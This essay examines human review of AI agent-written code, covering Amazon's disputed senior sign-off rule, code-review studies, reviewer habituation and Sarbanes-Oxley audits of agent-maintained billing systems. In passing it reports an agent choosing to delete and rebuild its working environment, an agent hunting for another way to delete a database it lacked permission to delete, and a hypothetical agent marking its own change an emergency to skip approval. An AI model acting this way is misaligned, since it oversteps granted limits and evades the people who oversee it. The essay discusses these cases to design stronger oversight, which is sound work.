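The healthcare operator signed off on every change herself because there was nobody else to do it. Amazon employs thousands of programmers, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior engineers in its retail business would have to approve any change that junior and mid-level engineers had made with AI. Amazon says it never introduced such a rule. What the rule could achieve is still worth examining, because many firms would think of it after a week of software failures.

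### From Cost Explorer to the checkout page

The first incident was a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, what they are spending. According to the Financial Times, which returned to the incident in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in.

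Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. Somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which a person or program works, and the company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident "entirely false". It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

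These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because an agent can choose a destructive step and an overly broad role can let the agent carry it out. PocketOS lost its database through a similar combination. Narrowing the role is probably the better fix, because it also protects against a careless person. But the label "user error" doesn't identify who decided how much an agent could do without asking anyone.

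Amazon's shop had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During the worst, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's technology, asked staff to attend the 10 March session of a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

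The briefing note for that meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a lot at once. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) also quotes the note on new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The newspaper attributed the sign-off rule to Treadwell's note.

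In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to its own systems rather than to AI, because they had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its own initial claims.

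Outsiders can't inspect Amazon's incident records or the note the newspaper saw. Amazon's statement and the note may also describe different periods. The statement covers about a week of outages that the meeting reviewed, while the note, as Roytburg reports it, described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Amazon could therefore be right about that week without having answered the claim about the longer pattern.

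### What Amazon confirmed about the rule

In its rebuttal, Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon more specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a different measure, a 90-day "reset" for about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. Treadwell wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. If these practices applied to every change in those systems, with or without AI, Amazon could have tightened approvals and still truthfully denied having a special rule for AI. That would also be easier to enforce, since nobody would need to find out whether an engineer had used AI. Amazon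 has not confirmed this reading. A 90-day measure that began in March would have ended in June.

The rule is therefore a reported requirement that Amazon denies, and no public evidence shows that it is in force now. Some commentary omits the dispute. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, for example, treats the additional senior reviews as fact and recommends them to other companies for critical changes. More recently, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) included a memo telling engineers that long-term outcomes are the best measure of their work. The memo describes counts of AI use and code changes as deeply flawed measures, though it says they have correlated well with results so far.

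The rule may not have prevented the failures Amazon has explained. The December failure came from a role's permissions, which a reviewer reading a code change might never see. In March, a senior colleague might have pointed out that the wiki page was out of date, but only if the engineer had said the advice came from there.

### What reviewers find in code written by people

Even before agents wrote much code, studies found that code review fell short of its reputation. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but only 14% of the comments were about defects. More suggested improvements to code that already worked.

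Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, also at Microsoft, reached a similar figure in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015). About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Much of the advice about maintenance helps whoever reads the code next, so it may matter less in a firm where nobody will. Tidiness still had some value for the OpenAI team, though, because its agents copied bad patterns from existing code.

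The 14% and 15% figures are shares of review comments, so they don't measure how many defects review catches. A reviewer who writes one comment, about the only serious fault in a change, scores 100%. If the same reviewer adds nine remarks about naming, the score drops to 10%, even though the review caught the same fault. To measure the share of defects caught, researchers need to know how many defects were in the code.

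*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), by Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk, used data from programmers on a training course who reviewed their own work and logged their defects. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour caught over half of the defects in their code, which still left many for testing to find. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. None found them all, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably more effective. This casts some doubt on a rule that relies on seniority, though the developers were new to the application and a senior engineer at Amazon would often know the system.

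Review does seem to reduce defects when people take part in it. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei, Adams and Hassan, 2014) examined three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. It estimated that components with low participation, such as changes approved without discussion, had up to five additional defects after release. The study is observational, so neglected components may have had other problems too, but it is evidence against treating an approval as equal to a review.

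### Approving what an agent wrote

A programmer reviewing a colleague's change can assume that the colleague understood it, but the reviewer of an agent's change may be the first person to try to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how much understanding people gain from prompting an agent and reviewing its edits. They asked 54 computer science students to build a tic-tac-toe variant as a web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

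The agent group finished faster and produced more accurate code, but then did much worse on questions about that code. They could inspect every edit and read the agent's summaries, yet nearly half of their responses to its edits were a click on "Accept all". Novices with an agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it, so working code was a poor measure of what its owner knew.

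Seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. This is weak evidence for careful review, because the groups were tiny and the careful group had also scored higher on a programming quiz beforehand (71% against 60%). Even the careful group averaged less than the students who wrote their own code. The study measured understanding, not the ability to spot defects, and its subjects were students with no reason to expect a quiz.

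Experienced developers behave more cautiously, at least when they are being observed. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 professionals using agents and surveyed another 99. Nine of the 13 were working in their own field and carefully reviewed every change. Three were working outside their field. They set requirements, monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output, and rejected some software it wanted to install, but did not necessarily read the code. The remaining developer wrote the code himself. So the developers read less of the code when the field was unfamiliar, and a senior engineer who approves work from several teams will often be reviewing unfamiliar work.

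Reviewers' attention can also fade with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' changes in public projects. It reports that as reviewers gained experience, their approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. The paper suggests that reviewers start to approve by reflex as their workload grows.

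A reviewer could also have learned, correctly, that an agent's work is usually fine. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that merged agent-written changes were slightly less likely than human-written ones to introduce a bug. Approval rates alone can't distinguish justified trust from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Reviewers' comments may not settle the question either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of the same 400 reviewers, found that their approvals shifted before their language did, so a manager who relies on lazy comments as a warning sign would get the warning too late.

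Agarwal and colleagues reported that a falling share of agent-written changes was merged with no human review. Each review could still be getting thinner, because they counted only whether a person had reviewed a change at all. They also found that 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% of human-written changes examined only by their own developer. Some of what looks like review is supervision of the agent. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 28% of the human comments on agent-written changes steered the agent instead of judging its code.

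### Fifty hours of reading

Suppose a senior engineer signs off for five colleagues, and each colleague's agents change 3,000 lines a week. Reading all 15,000 lines at 300 lines an hour would take 50 hours, which is more than a full working week.

The 15,000 lines are an assumption, but a reasonable one, since the OpenAI team's agents averaged about 46,000 lines a week for at most seven engineers. The reading speed comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which drew on reviews at Cisco and found that people detected defects best at under 300 lines an hour. Cohen's company sold review software, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. At Kemerer and Paulk's 200 lines an hour, reading the 15,000 lines takes 75 hours.

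Developers spend 10–15% of their time on review, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which is four to six hours in a 40-hour week. An engineer with six hours to review the 15,000 lines would need to approve about 40 lines a minute. Reading them at Cohen's pace would take the usual weekly review time of eight to thirteen developers.

Lines of code are a crude measure of review work. A reviewer can skim a renamed variable that appears in 500 places but may need an hour for one line that decides who can see salaries. Still, the total exceeds the available time by so much that asking reviewers to try harder can't close the gap.

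The firm could have an AI reviewer screen changes before people review them. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested such a reviewer on benchmark programs, some of them with planted faults. When asked to explain its verdict and propose a fix, the reviewer accepted only 0.8% of the faulty programs but rejected 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, in a batch of 100 programs with ten faulty ones, it would flag nearly all ten and about 14 correct ones. More than half of the rejections would be false alarms, and a person checking them could easily get used to overruling the reviewer. Changes to a large production system are also likely to be harder to judge than benchmark programs.

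An AI review doesn't necessarily help a human reviewer find serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who worked with AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned.

### What a meaningful review needs

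A firm could satisfy the reported Amazon rule by having a senior engineer click "approve" 40 times a day. Policies that require only human involvement have the same weakness. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of the 118 projects that had a policy, 74% required human involvement.

The evidence above suggests six more demanding conditions: competence, time, the right information, independence, the power to refuse, and a record of what the reviewer checked. Seniority is a poor substitute for competence, since experience didn't reliably help in the security trial and even professionals stop reading when code is unfamiliar. A firm can test competence more directly by slipping known faults into the review queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly project images of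 fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens. Testing reviewers this way would also show whether their attention had faded, which a firm can't tell from approval rates or comments.

Reviewers need more than the changed code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found them willing to review AI-written changes if each change had a limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and somebody who would answer questions and own it afterwards. At the online shop, the most useful information would be one sentence from the agent saying that it had applied the $200 limit to each refund separately. The finance manager could reject that approach without reading any code.

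A reviewer is independent if they did not run the agent and do not answer to someone who needs the change out today. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether reviewers have the power to refuse a change, but a firm where nobody has refused one all year should have to explain why. A platform's approval entry typically shows who approved a change and when, but not what that person opened, ran or skipped.

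The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 specifies whom organisations using these systems must put in charge of oversight.

| Condition | What a firm could show an outsider | Closest duty in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | How many planted faults the reviewer caught in this part of the system | Overseers must have the necessary competence and training |
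| Time | Lines approved per hour | None by name, though overseers must have the "necessary support" |
| Information | The request, the agent's interpretation of it, test results and known gaps | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output |
| Independence | The reviewer did not run the agent | None in general; for some biometric identification, two people must verify a match separately |
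| Power to refuse | Past refusals and what followed | Overseers must have authority, and be able to override the output or stop the system |
| Record | What the reviewer examined and what they left out | Users of the system must keep its logs, which need not show what a person checked |

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably the weakest remedy available. One student in Balepur's study rarely reviewed the agent's changes, even though the student expected this habit to do harm in the long run.

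These articles apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Coding tools, such as an agent that maintains refund software, are not normally among them. If agents build a system that ranks applicants, that system may well be high-risk, but Article 14 then covers human oversight of its rankings and does not require anyone to read its code. The articles are mainly useful here for their wording. A firm that borrowed that wording for code review would still have to add requirements for time, independence and a proper record.

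### Reviewing intentions, permissions and outcomes instead

One response to the 50 hours is that people should leave reading the code to machines and instead decide what the software is for, limit what agents can do, and check what happens. Amazon's own security leadership argues for part of this. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, as saying that people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions start out well but soon do poorly. He compares them to a nurse who answers every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false ones, misses a real emergency. Some financial supervisors have similar doubts.

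Brandwine's alternative is to track a responsible person throughout the process, even when nobody approves each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs show that the agent acted on behalf of Eric, not that Eric acted himself. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to delete it. Brandwine has had much better results when the prompt also explains the harm that deletion would cause. He doesn't claim that any of this is foolproof.

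The approach suits the failures Amazon has admitted to. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion in December, and Amazon says the March mistake should not have been able to spread so far. The approach also makes better use of people who can't program. The finance manager is the best judge of whether two coats in one order should count as one refund, and the healthcare operator could keep agents away from production data without understanding the agents' code. Professional developers already work partly this way. Eleven of the 13 whom Huang and colleagues observed took control of the design, mostly by writing or revising a plan before the agent started.

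But outcomes only help if somebody can see them. A missing permission check changes nothing on the screen until someone exploits it, and an unusable backup can look fine until somebody tries to restore it. Scenario tests let a person see more, within the limits described for StrongDM. The six conditions still apply when approval moves to a higher level, because a manager who has to approve 60 plans a day will skim them.

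Brandwine's principle that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does is clear and easy to enforce. But it could also put that person in Elish's moral crumple zone if they had no say over the agent's permissions. The Next Web reports that IBM criticises the human in the loop as "liability laundering", and a named owner could serve the same purpose. Naming an owner means more if that person can narrow the agent's permissions or switch it off.

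For most changes the reply seems right, and a firm that reviews plans and permissions properly will probably get more from its people than one that has them skim 15,000 lines. But people can still read a small part of the code. If 1,000 of those lines affect payments or access to records, a competent person can read them in under three and a half hours, which fits into the time developers already spend on review. Choosing the 1,000 lines is difficult. The shop could require a human reader for every change to the files that issue refunds, but a change elsewhere, such as to how it groups items into orders, could alter what counts as a single refund without touching those files.

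## Auditing financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A private firm can decide for itself which 1,000 lines of code a person should read, but a company whose shares trade on a US stock exchange must also satisfy an outside auditor. Its top executives must personally certify its accounts and the controls behind them. If agents maintain the billing system, the auditor has to collect evidence about code that nobody at the company has read.

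### What the Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that the report contains no material falsehood to their knowledge, that they are responsible for the company's controls, and that they have evaluated those controls. Section 906 requires them to certify separately that the report complies with securities law and presents the company's finances fairly. An executive who willfully signs a false Section 906 certification faces up to 20 years in prison.

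Section 404 covers internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are right. Section 404(a) requires management to assess these controls once a year and publish the result. Under section 404(b), a larger company's outside auditor also examines them and gives its own opinion. Many smaller companies are exempt from 404(b), but their executives must still certify the company's financial reports.

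The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for these audits. The main standard for internal controls is *AS 2201*, which dates from 2007.

Management designs, runs and assesses the controls. Internal auditors are employees who test the controls without running them, and they usually report to the board's audit committee. The outside auditor forms an independent opinion but may use some of the internal auditors' work. Under the PCAOB standard, the outside auditor can use more of that work when the internal auditors are competent and objective, and less when the risk is high. Auditors should not use the work of people with little objectivity, however skilled they are. The engineers who set up the agents may understand the billing system best, but the outside auditor can't simply adopt their tests of it. Internal auditors who can run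 their own tests therefore become more valuable.

### From a wrong invoice to the change log

Suppose a listed company rents out online storage and bills $1.2 billion a year. Agents change its billing system 4,000 times a year, or about 16 times each working day. The company employs programmers, but they don't have time to read most of the changes.

Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor starts with the accounts rather than the code. The standard suggests asking "what could go wrong?" in each important account. For revenue, one answer is that the system could bill customers at prices they never agreed to. She judges that such an error could be material, meaning large enough to influence an investor's decisions.

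She then looks for a control that addresses this risk. Before the billing system sends an invoice, it compares the price with the one in the customer's signed contract, and holds the invoice if they differ by more than 1%. She can test this check by submitting one invoice with the right price and another with a price 5% too high. An ordinary program that holds the second invoice today will hold an identical one tomorrow. Auditors can therefore often test an automated control once, whereas they would examine many examples of a manual one.

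This shortcut works only if nobody changes the program, or the contract prices it reads, after the test. The auditor therefore also tests the IT general controls, which cover access, software changes, development and operations, because automated financial controls depend on them. If an agent can rewrite the price check without anyone's approval, a successful test in June is weak evidence that invoices were checked correctly in November.

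Change management consists of the controls over which software changes reach production, how they are tested and who approves them. At the storage company, a change may go live only after it has passed the automatic tests and a person other than the one who started the agent has approved it. A poor auditor would rely on the engineering manager's word that people follow this rule. KPMG's *From Theory to Practice* (2026), the accounting firm's slides for a February webcast, describes an inspection finding against an audit team that relied on a manager's explanation of how reviews worked and did not check whether developers were testing their own changes. In another case, a team tested a manual procedure for separating duties, although the company enforced the separation mainly through settings in Azure DevOps, a tool for managing software changes.

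The auditor therefore inspects the settings of the tool that merges changes, to see who can approve what and whether an agent's account can approve anything. She also needs a complete list of the year's changes. KPMG describes auditors who concluded that nobody had made unauthorised changes to an accounting workflow, but their logs covered only IT staff and omitted the company's controller, who also had the rights to make changes. At the storage company, the list should come from the record of what went live. The auditor is looking for changes that skipped approval, and a list of approval requests would omit them.

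### What 25 clean samples prove

She picks 25 of the 4,000 changes at random and finds a proper approval for every one. The PCAOB standard sets no sample size, but 25 is a common choice for a control that operates many times a day. The calculation is the same as for the online shop's 3,000 clean scenario runs. If *p* is the share of changes that skipped the control, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^25, which falls to 10% when *p* is about 8.8%. She can therefore say with 90% confidence that fewer than about 9% of the changes, or some 350, skipped the control.

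| Changes sampled | Exceptions found | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Changes that may have skipped the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8.8% | About 350 |
| 25 | 1 | 14.7% | About 590 |
| 60 | 0 | 3.8% | About 150 |
| 230 | 0 | 1.0% | About 40 |

If each change takes 20 minutes to inspect, 25 take about a day and 230 take nearly two working weeks. Larger samples also do little to help find a single bad change. If exactly one of the 4,000 changes broke the price check, a sample of 25 has a 0.6% chance of including it.

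Auditors have reasons to accept a loose limit. The PCAOB standard does not require a control to work without deviation, and the auditor combines the sample with other evidence, such as the tool's settings. An unapproved change may also be correct. But the same sample was more reassuring when a company made 200 changes a year, because it left room for fewer than 20 unapproved ones.

To find unapproved changes, internal audit can check every change instead of a sample. It can match the record of everything that went live against the record of approvals and list every change without a match. A computer can do this for 4,000 changes in seconds, and the outside auditor can test the comparison and rerun it. KPMG includes a similar automated reconciliation among the controls that suit fast-changing software.

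Matching every change to an approval record shows only that somebody approved each change. The auditor still has to ask whether the approvers could have examined 16 changes a day. Planting faults in the review queue, as suggested for Amazon's reviewers, would give her better evidence than another 200 approval records.

### When one change has no approval

Suppose instead that one of the 25 changes has no approval. The agent had labelled it an emergency repair, and the tool lets emergency repairs go live without approval. A search of the log finds 140 more changes that went live this way.

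This is a deficiency in design. The tool worked as the company had configured it, but an agent should not be able to choose the label that exempts its own work from review. Under the PCAOB standard, a deficiency in operation, by contrast, occurs when a well-designed control fails in use, or when whoever performs it lacks the authority or competence to do so.

The auditor then judges how serious the deficiency is. She considers whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement, and how large the misstatement could be. If a material misstatement is reasonably possible, the company has a material weakness, and its internal control cannot count as effective, even if the system has never sent a wrong invoice and every figure in the accounts is right.

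The company might reply that another control would have caught any error. Each month, finance staff compare the total billed with the total expected from contracts and usage, and investigate any gap above 2%. The company bills about $100 million a month, so an error of just under $2 million could pass every month, adding up to nearly $24 million in a year. If the auditor has set materiality at $10 million, the comparison isn't precise enough to make up for the missing approvals. With a threshold of 0.5%, no more than $6 million could pass in a year, and she might conclude that the deficiency is not a material weakness.

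That conclusion depends on where the expected total comes from. KPMG warns that a manual check that uses a system's own data does not remove the need to examine that system. If finance staff take their usage figures from the billing system, an error in those figures will affect both totals, and the gap between them will stay small.

The company can also repair the control before its financial year ends, for instance by allowing only people to declare an emergency. The auditor's opinion on internal control covers the controls as they stand at year-end, so the repair can count if the new rule has been operating long enough by then for her to test it.

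### Recomputing invoices instead of reading code

Sarbanes-Oxley audits of financial controls have not required anyone to read code. KPMG says auditors face no "blanket requirement" to "document and explain all code". They need enough evidence that automated controls, data transfers between systems, and important reports work as intended. If a control is a simple setting, such as a 1% tolerance, they can inspect the setting. If it depends on custom logic, they may need to inspect the underlying code or run the logic themselves on independent data.

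Nearly everything in the storage company's billing system is custom logic, so the second option matters a great deal. The auditor could write a small program that calculates what each customer owed in October from the signed contracts and the storage meter readings, then compares the results with the invoices. Her program does not need to resemble the company's. If it covers every invoice for the month, there is no sampling error, and each mismatch identifies a customer and an amount. Either program could be at fault, so somebody then has to check each mismatch against the contract.

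Auditors call this kind of rerun re-performance. The PCAOB standard ranks it as the strongest test of a control, above inspecting documents, observing staff and asking questions. Asking questions is the weakest test and is never enough by itself. So when a company's staff can't explain their code, the auditor mostly loses the weakest kind of evidence.

The auditor would still lack explanations from staff. The standard recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end and asks staff what should happen at each step. A walkthrough is probably how she would learn about a discount that her own program had ignored.

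Matching invoices support the revenue figure but do not prove that the price check works. October may have had no wrong prices to catch, and the PCAOB standard forbids auditors from inferring that a control is effective because they found no errors. The auditor still has to submit an invoice with a wrong price and see whether the system holds it. The healthcare operator similarly reintroduced old faults to see whether her tests would fail.

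Recomputation is also only as independent as its inputs. If the auditor takes prices from a table that an agent has altered, her results will agree with the wrong invoices. If she asks the same model to write her program, it may misread the contracts in the same way. And if no customer cancelled an annual plan in October, she learns nothing about how the system handles refunds for cancelled annual plans.

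### Systems that hold no money

In the same slides, KPMG tells auditors not to treat IT as a "black box". In its example, sales data passed through a second system before reaching the accounts. The audit team had not established where the prices came from, what could corrupt the data inside that system, or which automated controls it contained. KPMG recommends involving IT specialists in the walkthrough and drawing a diagram of the system.

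The two pieces of advice are compatible. An auditor doesn't need to read the code if she knows what the system does to the data, where errors could enter and which control would catch them. The storage company has to employ or hire someone who can answer those questions. It could ask an agent to describe the billing system, but the auditor would have to check the description, because an answer to a question is the weakest kind of evidence.

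Auditors also have to decide which systems to examine. KPMG suggests asking whether a system handles data that end up in the accounts, whether it runs a key control, and whether later controls depend on its data. Auditors should also ask whether improper access or a defective change to the system could let someone bypass other controls. If every answer is no, they can generally leave the system out.

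KPMG applies these questions to a central system that manages employees' logins. The system stores no invoices or amounts, but it is in scope because accounting controls can depend on it. For example, if the accounting system lets only managers approve invoices over $10,000, it relies on the login system to identify the managers. A dishonest administrator could give their own account the finance director's permissions and approve fraudulent payments, even though the accounting system worked as designed.

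The same reasoning applies to the tools that run coding agents, although KPMG does not discuss them. Anyone who can change the agents' standing instructions, raise their permissions or alter the tests they must pass can affect every invoice without editing the billing code. An auditor who examines only the billing system and its approval records would miss these changes.

KPMG also gives an example of a system that auditors can leave out, a program that carries sales files from one system to another. The receiving system verifies that every file has arrived complete and unaltered, so it would catch a fault in the program. A company with a lot of unread code could use this approach deliberately, because for some components a reliable check on the output will cost less than an explanation of how they work.

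### Guidance that stops short of agent-written code

The PCAOB standard's provisions on testing controls and evaluating deficiencies do not mention AI. According to CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, newer PCAOB amendments on electronic information require auditors to test the relevant IT general controls but explicitly do not cover AI. Fieldguide, which sells audit software, reports that the PCAOB is researching whether AI calls for new guidance or changes to its standards.

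Companies commonly assess their controls against the 2013 framework of the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five US accounting and auditing bodies sponsor. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies that framework to companies that use AI in their operations, for example to match supplier invoices with orders. It leaves "non-AI change management" to older guidance, and in its one example of AI-written code, a human programmer reviews the code afterwards. It therefore doesn't directly address a billing system made of ordinary code that agents wrote and no person reviewed. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the document is guidance and doesn't change the 2013 framework.

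COSO's working definition of AI reliance is still useful here. A company relies on AI when it uses an AI system's output as part of its evidence that a financial control works. The company should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, justify how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions.

If the storage company's only evidence that anyone checked a change is an agent's approval, it clearly relies on AI in this sense. If an agent wrote the price check and a person confirmed that it works using test invoices, the company probably does not rely on AI, because the evidence comes from the test. On this reading, the extra documentation applies to the AI that checks the work and not to the AI that wrote it. That seems sensible, because an auditor can test the price check directly, whatever wrote it, but cannot directly test an agent's opinion that a change is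 safe.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, has so far preferred reminders to detailed rules. Ho, in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*, quotes Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant there, who said in June 2026 that AI was changing too fast for prescriptive guidance. Dusza was concerned that a small group of suitable people could traditionally change the systems behind a company's accounts, but companies now encourage employees at every level to build things with AI. He asked how often management updates its risk assessment to keep up. The storage company's auditor might ask how many people can now start an agent that changes the billing system.

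### Two instances of one model

Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change may not approve it. KPMG reminds companies that a person who reviews their own work has not performed a control. Suppose the storage company drops human approval and has one instance of a model write each change and another instance of the same model approve it. Each instance has its own account, which lacks permission to do the other's job.

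Separation of duties is meant to prevent fraud and catch mistakes, and this arrangement may do neither, even though the access records would show separate duties. Normally, a programmer who wants to divert money needs an accomplice to approve the change. But an engineer who can edit both agents' instructions could tell one to make the change and the other to approve it. COSO recommends separating the ability to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. The storage company would at least need different people to control each agent's instructions and permissions.

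Unintentional mistakes could still get through, because two instances of one model may overlook the same errors, as in StrongDM's case. COSO lists comparison across "independent AI models" as one way to validate AI output, but does not specify what makes models independent. Planting faults would test whether the approving agent misses the mistakes that the writing agent tends to make.

Companies have used software to approve software changes for years, and most refuse any change that fails its automatic tests. COSO also accepts an independent validation step that is "human or automated", at least for changes to AI systems themselves. A fixed test gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can check it by breaking the program and seeing whether the test fails. But a single successful trial proves much less about an AI reviewer, which may approve a change one day and reject an identical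 one the next.

Two instances of one model can therefore satisfy the rule's access requirement if different people control them. But the company should not count the second instance as its only independent check on a change that affects revenue. Small companies have long had too few employees to separate duties easily, and the PCAOB standard lets them use alternative controls if those are effective. The storage company could similarly have someone in the billing department check the results of every pricing change, even if nobody examines the code.

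### Carrying forward last year's tests

The PCAOB standard also allows a shortcut called benchmarking. If an auditor tested an automated control in an earlier year and can verify that it has not changed since, she may conclude, without repeating the test, that it still works. The controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also be effective, and she must keep testing them. Benchmarking suits stable programs, especially purchased software whose vendor does not let customers modify the code.

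A billing system that changes 16 times a day is a very poor candidate for this shortcut. If agents rewrote the price check 60 times during the year, a test in June covered only one of 61 versions. The company could still use the shortcut for a few important controls by moving each into a small, separate program that agents aren't permitted to edit. The auditor could then compare each program's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, with last year's.

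A program that nobody has edited can still stop working because something around it has changed. The PCAOB standard gives the example of a control designed for a file that contains only positive amounts, which fails once the file includes credits. An agent at the storage company could introduce credits for unused storage without editing the price check. If the check examines only charges, a customer could receive a credit of any size.

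For most of the system, the company would do better to repeat the tests than to justify skipping them. Benchmarking saves auditors' time, but a computer can submit a correct and an incorrect invoice after every change at almost no cost. The company would have to store the test where agents can't weaken it, and the auditor could verify the test's fingerprint and inspect the record of results, including any missed runs.

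The standard does not describe this arrangement, but it seems to serve the same purpose as benchmarking. It also fits Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, which argues that AI requires a shift from point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring. Deloitte advises management to agree early with internal and external auditors on what will count as evidence. The storage company should do this before it replaces its annual tests, because an auditor who first hears of the new method in December may not accept it.

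### Certifying what nobody can explain

Chief executives rarely read billing code, and they have always relied on other people's assurances when signing off on financial controls. In many companies, the head of billing confirms in writing that the billing controls worked, the controller collects such confirmations, and the chief financial officer relies on the controller. At a company that relies on agents, the person who gives the first confirmation may know only that the tests passed.

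Section 302 requires executives to evaluate the controls but not to explain the code, so they may still be able to sign when nobody can read the code. If the head of billing can describe what the price check must do, show that it held a wrong invoice last week, and name everyone who can change it, the finance chief has a reasonable basis for signing. If nobody knows which prices the system compares, or whether it compares any, the executives have nothing to evaluate. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors consider how much assurance would satisfy "prudent officials" in running their own affairs, and it is hard to imagine such officials accepting the second situation.

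The way a company words its controls also matters, because the auditor has to determine whether the person who performs a control is competent to do so. If a control requires the billing manager to review each code change and she can't read code, the control is deficient even if she signs off conscientiously. If it requires her to compare 12 test invoices with the contracts behind them, she may be the best person at the company to perform it. A company that has code nobody there can read should rewrite any controls that require a review nobody can perform.

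The company can also hire someone who has the missing knowledge. When auditors assess the competence of the people responsible for financial reporting, the PCAOB standard lets them take into account outside parties who assist the company, an allowance intended mainly for smaller companies. A consultant who understands the billing system could therefore help fill the gap, although the company would need to be able to reach that person when something breaks.

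On 3 December 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, published a statement on the use of "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, in financial reporting. Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the statement's subtitle as "The Guiding Principles Still Hold". According to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026), Hohl emphasised that management remains responsible for the accuracy of the accounts and the effectiveness of internal controls, and cannot pass that responsibility to technology vendors. If a vendor updates its model and the agents start writing worse billing code, the storage company's executives are still responsible for the invoices.

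The criminal penalties in section 906 apply to executives who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements. An honest executive is therefore unlikely to go to prison over a fault in code that nobody had read. Claiming ignorance would be much harder for an executive who signed after the company's engineers had warned that they couldn't tell how the system calculates revenue.

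## Rules for payment and permission code: card standards and bank examiners

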